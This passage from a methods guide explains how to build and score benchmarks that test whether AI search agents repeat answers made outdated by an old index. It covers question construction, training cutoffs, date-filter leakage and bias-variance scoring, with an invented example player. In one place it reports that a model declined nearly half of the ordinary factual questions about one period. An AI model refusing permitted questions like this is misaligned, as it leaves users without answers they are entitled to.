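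More than half of the questions take two steps, such as naming the head coach of the team that Ronaldo plays for. Both the team and the coach can change, so an outdated answer might be the old team's current coach or the current team's former coach. One-step questions are better for a time-shifted set because the outdated answer is clearer. But some of them are about a player's previous team. After Varga leaves Denver, the correct answer to such a question is "Denver", so an agent that always says "Denver" would get it right.

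When a database is updated late, the answers to questions built from it can be out of date. Meem and colleagues list such delays in Wikidata as a limitation.

### Official reversals of guidance, law and software rules

Health agencies, legislatures and software makers often replace rules publicly. The new document usually has a date and may name the one it replaces, so a tester gets both the old and new answers from an authoritative source. But a law may take effect months after it is published, and the old rule may still govern earlier cases. New medical advice may apply to only some patients, or another agency may still recommend what the first one has dropped. The question has to specify whose rule it is about and to whom the rule applies.

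In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated questions from the day's news and had people review a sample. Reviewers rejected a question about the number of virus strains that updated HPV vaccines protected against as of 22 March 2025, because it was ambiguous and a model might have answered it from older information.

In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) built four small question sets about software, each with 20 to 30 pairs of statements, covering renamed functions, changed settings, version upgrades and restructured programming interfaces. In a typical pair, a made-up service runs on port 8000 and later on port 8080. A model cannot have learned the service's port number in training, so if it gives the old number, it very probably took it from the documents.

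Changes to public software are less clear-cut. A function's old name remains correct for anyone who still runs the old version, so a question about it has to specify the version. Yadav's statements also follow fixed templates with one value each, while real documentation is much messier.

### Automatic benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks generate new questions on a schedule, mainly so that models cannot have memorised the answers. *LiveSearchBench* compares an earlier and a later copy of Wikidata and extracts newly added facts, which appear only in the later copy, and updated facts, whose subject and relation appear in both copies but with different values. The pipeline pools the two groups, writes questions from them and keeps only those for which a database query returns exactly one answer. The published set has 600 questions, half from changes between September and December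 2021 and half from changes between May and August 2025.

Pooling makes sense for a test of search, but a time-shifted set can use only the updated facts, and even these need a stricter definition. If a couple has a second child, the later copy contains a value that differs from the earlier one, yet the first child is still a correct answer. When a player changes teams, on the other hand, Wikidata normally keeps the old team and adds an end date. For subject s and relation r, a tester should therefore require that

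(s, r, old value) holds at T₀ but not at T₁, and

(s, r, new value) holds at T₁ but not at T₀.

*LiveNewsBench* deliberately excludes changing answers. Its pipeline gathers several news articles about each major event, and GPT-5.1 writes a question that requires more than one of them, under instructions to avoid questions whose answers may change. The release described in the paper has 340 test questions about events in November and December 2025. From these, Zhang and colleagues selected 200 that a person had checked, rejecting about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. Without internet access, no model answered more than 21.5% of the 200 correctly, far below the scores on FreshQA. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension with answers that change as events unfold.

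Li and colleagues' pipeline produces about 2,000 questions from a day's news for roughly four dollars. Most concern new facts, but some concern old ones, such as the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. News articles often repeat background that has been true for decades, so an article's date doesn't show that the answer is new or that it replaced an earlier one.

### How soon answers change

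The right gap between T₀ and T₁ depends on how often the answers change. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026, *How often do Answers Change?*) sorted the 4,031 questions in their RecencyQA set into twelve classes, from questions whose answers are likely to change within an hour to questions whose answers should never change. Slightly more than half of the initial questions came from FreshQA, PAT-Questions and another existing set, and a language model generated the rest.

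Piryani and colleagues also recorded whether how often a question's answer changes depends on circumstances. They call a question non-stationary if its class changes over time, and stationary otherwise. The president of the United States typically changes every few years, regardless of events. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games, then stays the same until the next Games. In RecencyQA, 28% of the questions are non-stationary.

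These labels are fairly rough. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the most common class became its label. If the 13 classifications differed, the question counted as non-stationary, even when three other models had voted that it was stationary. But a question that is hard for the model to classify would produce the same disagreement. On a sample of 240 questions, the majority label from three human annotators matched the class in 76% of cases and the stationarity label in 78%.

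The classes are still useful for choosing questions. Suppose a fact changes at random, on average once every m months. The probability that it changes exactly once in a window of w months is

P = (w/m) · e^(−w/m)

In a six-month window, this gives a probability of 30% for a fact that changes about once a year and 9% for one that changes every five years. The probability is 1.5% for a fact that changes monthly, because it will usually have changed several times. The question then has several superseded answers, and pages of different ages may contain different ones. The most productive facts are those that change about once per window, for which the probability peaks at 37%.

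The formula assumes a constant rate, which is wrong for non-stationary questions. For example, a basketball player is much more likely to change teams in July than in May, so a window that includes the summer will catch more transfers than an equally long one that does not.

### Controls, hints and awkward answers

Questions whose answers have not changed help distinguish an outdated index from a poor search, because an agent with a working search should answer them equally well from an old or new copy. But they have to resemble the questions whose answers have changed. Yadav used two unchanged sets, one about a software project and one about a long dialogue. An ordinary retrieval system scored 86% on the project questions but only 30% on the dialogue questions, within its 20% to 43% range on the four sets of changed facts. The dialogue questions were hard for reasons other than age, so comparing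 them with the changed facts would not reveal the effect of age. A better control keeps the wording of a changed question and replaces only the subject, for instance with a player who stayed with the same team.

A test can be too easy if one of two documents carries a marker such as "legacy" or "deprecated", because a model can pick the other without being able to track changes. Yadav therefore proposes a marker-free rule, under which the old and new statements must be identical except for the value, and nothing in the wording may indicate which is current. Removing a marker from an earlier benchmark cut the baseline systems' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Yadav develops a memory product that relies on the order in which statements arrive, so a test with no other clue favours it. This is a reason to treat the product's scores with caution, but the problem with markers is still real.

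Sometimes the value itself hints at which answer is newer. When Yadav did not allow the ordinary retrieval system to abstain, the system gave the old value for 15% of the version upgrades, compared with 35% to 40% in the other three sets, probably because a higher version number looks newer. The difference amounts to only a handful of questions, but it would be sensible to keep questions with rising numbers in a separate group.

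If an index is made from real pages, testers should keep the dates and labels, since an agent would see them in use. They can still keep hints about the change out of the question. For example, "Which team does Varga play for after the trade?" reveals that there was a trade, so an agent might distrust a page that does not mention one.

The outdated and current answers each need a full list of acceptable forms. Meem and colleagues attached every alias in Wikidata to each answer, so that "Man United" counts as Manchester United F.C. If testers list aliases only for the current answer, they will misclassify some outdated answers as other errors. A question can also have two correct answers, as when a footballer plays for both a club and a national team. In that case, testers should specify in the question which one they mean.

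Old answers can become correct again. Vu and colleagues give the example of the television series *Succession*, which had won the latest Emmy for best drama when they wrote their paper and had also won in 2020. A model trained in 2021 could give the right answer from old information. A tester who compared only the 2020 answer with the latest one would class the question as unchanged, although another series had won in between. To avoid this, testers should check the whole sequence of answers and drop questions whose current answer was also correct earlier.

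Sources may also date a change differently, some to its announcement and others to the day it took effect. Testers can record the earliest and latest plausible dates and make sure that no index copy or question is dated between them.

### One question from source text to finished item

Suppose a tester compares an online encyclopedia's article on Jonas Varga as it stood on 1 May and 1 September 2026. The opening sentence has changed from "Jonas Varga is a guard who plays for Denver" to "Jonas Varga is a guard who plays for Chicago", and this pair passes the filter. In another sentence, an editor has replaced "He" with "Varga", which the filtering rules discard. The rules also discard a new sentence, "In July 2026 Varga joined Chicago", because it is a pure addition, but the tester keeps it as evidence of when he changed teams.

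A language model might first draft the question "Which team did Varga join in July 2026?" The old sentence does not answer it, so the tester asks for another draft. The question "Which team does Jonas Varga play for?" can be answered from either sentence and does not hint at a transfer.

The tester then looks up the date of the move. According to news reports, the teams agreed on the trade on 3 July and completed it on 8 July. The tester can safely treat Denver as the correct answer before 3 July and Chicago as the correct answer from 8 July, and avoids the days in between. Varga's career record lists only Portland and Denver before the move, so Chicago is not an old answer that has become correct again.

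As controls, the tester asks the same question about one player who stayed in Denver and one who stayed in Chicago. If an agent using the May copy gets both right but answers Denver for Varga, a general search failure is unlikely to be the cause.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which team does Jonas Varga play for? |
| Current answer | Chicago, from 8 July 2026 |
| Superseded answer | Denver, until 3 July 2026 |
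| Older answer | Portland, recorded separately |
| Accepted forms | Each team's full name, nickname and abbreviation |
| Evidence | The opening sentence in both copies, and news reports of the trade |
| Unchanged questions | The same question about a player who stayed in Denver and one who stayed in Chicago |
| Next review | 1 January 2027 |

If Varga changes teams again before the review, Chicago becomes a superseded answer too, and the tester has to update the item before using it for a later date.

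## Setting the dates of the model, the index and the question

A finished item records when its fact changed. Before using the item, testers also have to set the dates of the model, the index and the question, because the order of all four dates determines what testers can learn from an answer.

The change date, F, is the day the new answer replaced the old one. The training cutoff, M, is the date after which the model's training data holds little or nothing. The index date, I, is the date of the snapshot that the agent searches. The question date, Q, is the date the question is about. It can differ from the day of the test, so a question about 1 December 2026 has the same answer if someone repeats the test a year later. In a time-shifted test, Q comes after F, because the old answer would be right on any earlier date. Ahmed and colleagues changed only the question date and left the documents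 unchanged.

### Four cases

Suppose Q is 1 December 2026, and Varga completed his move from Denver to Chicago on 8 July. The testers have two models, one with training data that ends in January 2026 and one with training data that ends in September 2026. They also have two copies of the basketball pages, from 1 May and 1 September, so there are four ways to pair a model with a copy.

| Case | Order of the dates | Answer without documents | Answer with the index |
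|---|---|---|---|
| Both up to date (September model, September copy) | F before M and I | Chicago | Chicago |
| Only the index out of date (September model, May copy) | I before F, F before M | Chicago | Denver, if the model follows the pages |
| Only the model out of date (January model, September copy) | M before F, F before I | Denver, or an abstention | Chicago |
| Both out of date (January model, May copy) | M and I before F | Denver, or an abstention | Denver |

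The second case is the best test of whether an outdated index lowers accuracy, because the model can answer correctly on its own. If it answers Chicago without the index and Denver with the May copy, the retrieved pages changed its answer. The third case is the usual reason for adding retrieval. If the agent still answers Denver there, either the search missed the new page or the model repeated what it had learned in training. Testers can use the first case to find out whether an up-to-date index also makes answers steadier.

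When the model and the index are both out of date, a Denver answer cannot show that the index caused the error, because the model would probably have given it anyway. Suppose the January model answers Denver nine times in ten without documents and every time with the May copy. The documents can account for only one extra Denver answer in ten, and nobody can tell which one. Switching to the September copy doesn't show whether the index caused the error either, because the old pages may only have failed to correct the model's own mistake. This case can still show whether the index makes answers more consistent, provided the answers vary without documents.

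A fact that has changed twice since the training cutoff avoids the problem. Suppose Varga had joined Denver from Portland in March 2026 rather than years earlier. The January model would then answer Portland from memory, Denver with the May copy and Chicago with the September copy. Because each source gives a different answer, Denver would almost certainly have come from the index. Ouyang and colleagues' automated Wikipedia comparison finds facts of this kind, but their published questions are about changes in 2024, before the training cutoffs of current models. Testers would have to rerun the comparison on recent copies.

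### Why a training cutoff is blurred

The table treats M as a single day, but a model's knowledge usually tapers off over months. In the opening example, the model's training data ended just after Varga's move, so its dates place it in the second case when it uses the spring copy. Yet without documents it answered "Chicago" only two times in ten.

Not all companies mean the same thing by "cutoff". Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff", both June 2026 for that model. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the company gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of July 2025. A fact that changed in April 2025 falls between the two dates.

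Different parts of the training data can also have different ages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of one source, such as Wikipedia, actually matches. They estimated this date by testing the model on successive versions of the same documents. It often differed drastically from the reported cutoff, partly because web crawls contain many old copies of pages.

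*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates models' cutoffs from their answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Each answer is scored from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average score drops. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, averaging 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Only the second drop is close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the drop came in September 2023, although its declared cutoff was in mid-2024. Asking a model for its cutoff is no more reliable than using the declared date, since gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021. Refusals complicate these estimates. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer nearly half the questions about the period between its two drops, so part of the first drop may reflect caution rather than missing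 knowledge.

Newer models' knowledge also tails off gradually. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy fell over eight months, from October 2025 to its lowest level in June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy also reached its lowest level in June 2026, four months after the cutoff that OpenAI declares. The date of the low point also depends on the subject. Haiku 5.5 reached it in March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic policy. Anthropic gives June 2026 as that model's cutoff, so the August result suggests that such estimates can be off by a couple of months.

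A falling score is not enough to show where a model's training data ends. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' cutoffs. None of the models could have memorised the outcomes, but four did better on the older half of the questions because they knew more about the circumstances of events close to their cutoffs.

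With slopes this long, testers could sensibly leave out facts that changed within about a year before the declared cutoff or half a year after it. Those who need a closer estimate can measure the boundary themselves cheaply. In *HindsightBench* (2026), a full audit of a mid-priced commercial model, using only its public interface, cost between $19 and $30.

### Checking what a model knows of a change

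Even a precise cutoff would not show what a model knows about a particular fact. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events without giving them any documents. Five models answered between 41% and 78% of the questions correctly on events from before their cutoffs, and six models answered between 1.3% and 10% correctly on later events. Lai and Huang therefore sort the questions separately for each model, by whether it answers them correctly without documents. They ask each question once, which is enough to sort thousands of items.

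A model can also get a closed-book question wrong despite having learned the answer. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the province of millions of addresses that day. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, used the reform to test 67 models. They asked which province an old address is in, and worded each question in three ways: plainly, with a date after the reform ("as of" a given month), and with the reform named. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province on at least half of the questions that named the reform. At least 20 models met this threshold, but 14 of them gave the new province alone on at most 11% of the plain questions. For some of these 14, adding only a date brought this up to 100%.

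Naming the reform could help a model guess, so Phan and Nguyen included two checks. Naming it should make little difference on provinces that kept their names, and it should not help models that fail the test. They also found that models can know a reform's main changes without knowing its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could all say what happened to every abolished province. But they could say which new ward (the smallest administrative unit) an old one had joined only 40% to 65% of the time, even with the reform named.

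For Varga, the three versions would be "Which team does Jonas Varga play for?", "As of December 2026, which team does Jonas Varga play for?" and "After the trade in July 2026, which team does Jonas Varga play for?" If a model answers Chicago only to the third, it has learned of the move but doesn't use that knowledge by default. Its dates put it in the second case of the table, but its answers to the plain question look like those of the fourth. Assigning questions to cases by the closed-book answers is therefore safer than assigning them by the published cutoff. The third version belongs only in this preliminary check.

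The position of the question date also matters. In a follow-up on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question. With reasoning switched off, ten of twelve models still gave only the old province on 68% to 100% of the questions. For most models, the date helped more when it was in the question itself. The follow-up was not part of the original plan and used single runs, but it is enough reason to put the date in every question and keep the wording identical with and without the index.

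### Making an index of known age

The most dependable way to get an index of known age is to build it from a snapshot of the whole knowledge base. *SF-QA* (Lu, Lee and Zhao, 2021) provides shared, searchable copies of English Wikipedia from 2016, 2018 and 2020. The paper tested the same system with each copy, using one set of questions written from the 2016 Wikipedia. The system gave exactly the expected answer 59.3% of the time with the 2016 copy, 46.5% with the 2018 copy and 46.4% with the 2020 copy. The date of the index therefore has to fit the date of the answer key, even if a newer copy is available. The scores do not separate facts that had changed from passages that editors had rewritten or deleted.

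A snapshot freezes the text that the agent can read, but the search function needs to be frozen too. Some researchers have used a live search engine to rank pages and then returned stored copies, but the order of the results still depends on what is relevant now. A new page about Varga in Chicago might move the old roster page up or down the list, even if the agent never sees the new page.

Using archived revisions takes less work when only a few pages matter. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, so testers can assemble an old and a new set long after the change. For each article about a Vietnamese province or district, Phan and Nguyen took the last version that predated parliament's adoption of the reform on 12 June 2025 and did not yet describe it. For the new set, they took the last version from before 2026, provided it was later than 15 July 2025. This leaves out the confusing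 weeks in between. But most wards have no article, so Phan and Nguyen generated 1,279 of their 2,281 passages from official tables. Such passages are tidier than real pages. A small set of chosen pages also lacks the thousands of irrelevant ones that a real search has to filter out.

The third method, searching the live web with a date filter, takes the least work and is the least reliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. The study used 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, it ran 10 to 20 searches with the date filter set to before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. A language model then rated every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

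About a third of all pages contained information from after the cutoff. Searches returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. These ratings are approximate. The model matched human labels exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, though most disagreements were by a single step.

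El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets through:

- Someone updates an old page. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- A sidebar shows new headlines next to an old article.
- A page carries the wrong date. One gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A page leaves something out. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war suggests that there wasn't one.

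Searches with older cutoffs leaked more, because pages had had more time to change. For questions opened in 2021, 46% of the pages from Google contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. The leaks also made a forecasting model look much better than it was. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored 0.24 with clean pages, the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

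In a time-shifted test, a leak puts the new answer into an index that is supposed to be old. Some runs would then find "Chicago" in the spring pages, and the outdated answer would look rarer and less consistent than it would with a truly old index. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots instead, though they did not test them. Commercial search agents may also read cached copies whose age the tester can't set.

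### Revision dates and fetch dates

Every stored page has two dates, the date someone last edited the text and the date someone copied it. If a tester downloads the 1 May version of Varga's article in December, the index date I is still 1 May, because it has to describe the contents.

Language models can confuse the date a page was revised with the date it was fetched. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an older and a newer revision of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and a fetch date, and asked a question that the newer one answers. In one condition, the newer revision's fetch date was the question date and the older revision's was the day after. In the other, they swapped the two fetch dates and kept the texts, revision dates and question the same.

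On 595 pages, the swap lowered the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in all five open-weight models. Qwen2.5 72B's share, for instance, fell from 77% to 28%. In most cases where a model no longer answered correctly, it gave the superseded answer instead. Telling the models to ignore the fetch date hardly helped.

The swap affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 much less, changing their scores by about two points at most on 128 of the Wikipedia pages. The effect also depended on the fetch dates being close to the question date. When both fetch dates were months after it, swapping them lowered the open-weight models' scores by 0 to 6 points. Oh and colleagues chose nearly all the fetch dates themselves, so the results do not show how often the effect occurs in deployed systems.

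If the prompts for the old and new indexes show different fetch dates, differences in the answers may come from the dates as well as the text. Leaving out the fetch dates is the simplest way to avoid this. When an archive contains several revisions, testers can also give the model only the latest one from before the question date. Oh and colleagues found that, for questions about the earlier of two dates, this raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points over showing both revisions.

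### An old index is not outdated for every question

An index can be a year old and still contain the right answer to most questions. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared snapshots of software documentation and code from October 2024 and October 2025. It used 203 questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. One language model broke the accepted answers into 640 key facts, and another judged whether any document in each snapshot supported them.

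The documentation changed a great deal in that year, and LangChain's own collection shrank by two thirds. The 2025 snapshot still supported 639 of the 640 facts, but many of the supporting documents had moved. The share from LangChain's main collection fell from 51% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, while the collections of other projects, such as its competitor LlamaIndex, supplied more.

Kuissi and colleagues put old questions to a newer collection, whereas a time-shifted test puts new questions to an older one. A question about a feature added in mid-2025 would fail on the 2024 snapshot no matter how many of the old facts had lasted. A document can also support an answer that is out of date. If LangChain renamed a function and another project's guide kept the old name, the guide would still count as support for the old answer. The 639 facts may therefore have survived because they remained true,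 or because outdated statements persisted in the new index.

Whether an index is outdated thus depends on the question. In the notation of the previous section, where a(t) is the correct answer at time t, an index from date I is outdated for a question about date Q if

a(I) ≠ a(Q)

If a fact changes at random, on average once every m months, and old answers do not become correct again, the probability that an index w months old is outdated for it is

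P = 1 − e^(−w/m)

A year-old index is outdated for about 18% of facts that change every five years on average and 63% of facts that change once a year on average. In a test with 80 questions about the first kind of fact and 20 about the second, the index would be outdated for about 27 questions and up to date for the other 73. The same model and index can fall under the first case of the table on one question and the second case on the next, so testers have to compare the dates for each question.

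### How accuracy falls as the model and the news get older

Daily Oracle, a set of questions generated from the news, shows both kinds of ageing. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 31,510 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. The models had to predict each event as if it had not happened yet. Without documents to consult, their average accuracy fell over the five years from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice questions. The decline often became steeper after the training cutoff. The annual decline in GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy was about 4% before its cutoff and 19% after it.

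Dai and colleagues then gave the models five news articles per question and varied how recent the articles could be. For an event on day d, the search covered articles from 2019 up to

min(d − 1, R)

where R is a retrieval cutoff that works like the index date. The first term keeps out articles that report the outcome. For Mixtral 8x7B, accuracy dropped just after each retrieval cutoff, compared with a search that ran up to the day before the event, and later cutoffs gave better results. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles than without them when the retrieval cutoff was earlier than its own training cutoff. This is what one would expect if old documents displaced newer knowledge, as in the second case of the table.

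Accuracy still declined over time when the models were given recent articles. Even with the article a question came from, most models did worse on later events, although some scored around 90%. Dai and colleagues think the models' internal knowledge was too outdated for them to interpret new articles well. The questions may also have become harder for reasons unrelated to outdated knowledge.

Daily Oracle supports the expectation that old news hurts accuracy, but it provides little evidence on whether models repeat outdated answers. Most of its questions are about new events and have no outdated answer to repeat. Dai and colleagues also counted only right and wrong answers, so their results do not show whether models given old articles made the same mistake each time.

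## Scoring repeated answers against the old and the new answer

To find out whether a model repeats an outdated answer, testers have to ask each question several times in every condition they want to compare, and record how often the model is wrong and which wrong answer it gives. For Varga, they might ask "As of 1 December 2026, which team does Jonas Varga play for?" ten times each without documents, with the May copy of the basketball pages and with the September copy. Each run starts in a fresh session, so the agent cannot see its earlier answers. The model, its settings and the wording stay the same throughout.

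### Grouping and labelling the answers

The testers then group the answers by meaning rather than by exact wording, because a model often words the same answer differently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the final responses matched word for word, even when the model had used the same tools in the same order.

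Each group then gets one of the four labels: "current" for Chicago, "superseded" for Denver, "other wrong" for any other team, or "abstention". Portland, the answer before Denver, counts as "other wrong".

Some responses are hard to label. "Varga left Denver for Chicago in July" names both teams but gives the current answer, while "Denver or Chicago" chooses neither, so it counts as an abstention. "Denver, as of my last update" is harder to label because a careful reader might check it, but many would believe that Varga plays for Denver. It therefore seems reasonable to label it superseded unless the response also expresses doubt that he is still there. Testers should set these rules before they see any responses.

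They also need to keep the answers themselves, because a run that produces Toronto and one that produces Portland get the same label but do not agree.

A score for how well an answer fits the retrieved documents cannot replace the labels. González and Díaz (2026) propose such a score in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* and point out that it does not measure truth.

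### Three measures

Let p_a be the probability that a run gives answer a to a particular question in a particular condition. Accuracy is then the probability of the current answer, and the agreement rate is

G = Σ p_a²

Testers do not know these probabilities and have to estimate G from a limited number of runs. Squaring the observed shares makes agreement look too high, because this in effect compares each run with itself as well as with the others. If n_a of n runs gave answer a, an unbiased estimate is

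Ĝ = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

This is the share of matching pairs among all pairs of different runs. Varga's closed-book answers were five Denver, two Chicago, one Portland and two abstentions. If the two abstentions count as the same answer, the share is (20 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 90, or 0.27, compared with 0.34 from summing the squared shares.

The simpler method overestimates agreement by (1 − G)/n on average, so the error is largest where agreement is low. With ten runs, it would give about 0.35 for a true rate of 0.28 and about 0.84 for a true rate of 0.82. It would therefore understate how much an index makes the answers more consistent.

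The third measure is the rate of consistent outdated errors, which is the share of time-shifted questions that produce one. Testers have to choose a threshold for "nearly all" runs, such as nine out of ten. If a model gives the superseded answer with probability 0.9 on every question, about 74% of the questions will meet a threshold of nine out of ten, but only 35% will meet a threshold of ten out of ten. With a probability of 0.3, about one question in 7,000 would meet the nine-out-of-ten threshold. Testers should set the threshold in advance and keep it and the number of runs the same in every condition.

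### A worked example

In this invented example, every time-shifted question has the same answer probabilities.

| Condition | Current answer | Superseded answer | Three other answers | Accuracy | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 each | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Outdated index | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Up-to-date index | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Without documents, the agreement rate is 0.4² + 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.28. Comparing labels instead of answers would treat the three other answers as one and give 0.34. With either index, the rate is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

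The outdated index raises agreement from 0.28 to 0.82 and lowers accuracy from 0.40 to 0.10. But the up-to-date index raises agreement just as much, so the agreement rate cannot be used to tell which index is out of date.

Suppose these are 20 questions in a set of 100, and the other 80 are unchanged. On the unchanged questions, the outdated index gives an accuracy of 0.90 and an agreement rate of 0.82. The closed-book figures are the same for both kinds of question.

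| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with the outdated index | Agreement without documents | Agreement with the outdated index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 unchanged | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 20 changed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| All 100 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

Pooled accuracy is (80 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.74. The outdated index cut accuracy on the changed questions to a quarter of what it had been, but the bottom row shows only that overall accuracy and consistency rose. If each question is run ten times and the threshold is nine, about 15 of the 20 changed questions would count as consistent outdated errors with the outdated index, and almost certainly none would without documents.

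Pooled accuracy can hide a large number of changed facts. If the answers to a share s of the questions have changed, pooled accuracy with the outdated index is 0.9 − 0.8s, which stays above 0.4 until s reaches 62.5%. In a set of ordinary questions, the share would probably be far smaller.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate steady errors from scattered ones by splitting a model's error into bias, its systematic part, and variance, which comes from fluctuations. In the classical version, the fluctuations come from retraining the model on different data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead kept each model fixed and measured how its answers varied over repeated runs, the measurement a time-shifted test needs.

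For right-or-wrong answers, there are several competing definitions. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) describes the one from Kohavi and Wolpert's *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (1996) as the most widely used. If the answer key is certain, the error rate is the sum of squared bias and variance. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Survival Analysis Problems* (2011) gives the formulas for both terms, and the one for variance depends only on the agreement rate:

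variance = ½(1 − Σ p_a²) = ½(1 − G)

Subtracting this from the error rate, 1 − A, where A is accuracy, leaves

bias² = ½(1 + G) − A

In the worked example, the terms are as follows:

| Condition | Squared bias | Variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Outdated index | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Up-to-date index | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both indexes reduce variance by the same amount, but they have opposite effects on bias. The formula for bias shows that bias must rise if agreement rises and accuracy does not. The claim is that an outdated index lowers variance but raises bias. Kohavi and Wolpert also warn that estimates based on plain frequencies are biased, so testers should use the corrected agreement rate here too.

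Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, defines bias and variance differently, which makes it easier to see why lower variance can raise error. Bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. Variance, V, is the probability that a run gives an answer other than the most common one.

When a model's most common answer is right, every other answer is an error, so more consistent answers are better. When the most common answer is wrong, some of the other answers may be correct. Suppose Chicago is correct, and a model answers Denver 60% of the time and Chicago 40%. Its bias is 1, its variance is 0.4 and its error rate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If an old roster page makes it answer Denver 90% of the time and Chicago 10%, its variance falls to 0.1 and its error rate rises to 0.9.

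With more than two possible answers, only the departures that land on the correct one help. Domingos's rule for a question whose most common answer is wrong is then

error = 1 − V × P(current answer | not the most common answer)

If the model answers Denver 60% of the time, Chicago 20% and Portland 20%, V is still 0.4. But only half of the answers other than Denver are right, so the error rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

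Hägele and colleagues note that averaging Domingos's bias and variance over a set of questions and adding the two averages does not give the total error, because variance increases the error on some questions and reduces it on others. Kohavi and Wolpert's terms do add up to the total error, which makes them more suitable for a whole test set.

Hägele and colleagues also calculate the share of a model's error that comes from variance. In the worked example, it is 60% without documents, 10% with the outdated index and 90% with the up-to-date one. The share can therefore be high even when a model makes very few errors. In their experiments on science questions and programming tasks, the share was higher when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between runs on the same question, although the longer and shorter runs were about equally accurate. An agent with an index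 takes search steps that a closed-book answer does not need, and these may partly offset the documents' effect of making its answers more consistent.

Consistency is a useful sign of accuracy when most errors come from random variation between runs. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task in half by how similar the agent's sequence of tools was from run to run. The agents were right 90% of the time in the more consistent half and 61% in the other. Yagubyan therefore suggests using this similarity to judge reliability without an answer key. But the tasks did not test for outdated data. An agent that searches the May copy, opens Varga's roster page and answers Denver on every run would get a perfect similarity score.

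### Counting abstentions

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) reports both "selective" accuracy, which excludes abstentions, and "overall" accuracy, which counts them as incorrect. The agent abstained on only 35 of 1,034 diagnosis cases, so its accuracy on exact diagnoses differs by two or three percentage points between the two measures.

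Abstentions may be much more common in a time-shifted test, especially if the agent can see that its pages are old. Suppose an agent using the May copy answers Denver nine times and Chicago once. After the testers add a date to each page, it abstains eight times and gives each answer once. Overall accuracy stays at 0.1, even though eight of the nine false answers have disappeared. Selective accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the agent look much better at finding the right team than it is. Reporting the shares of all four labels avoids both problems.

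Abstentions also affect the agreement rate. If testers count them as the same answer, the rate for the agent with dated pages is 56/90, or 0.62, almost entirely because it keeps declining to answer. If testers leave them out, only two answers remain and they disagree, so the rate is zero.

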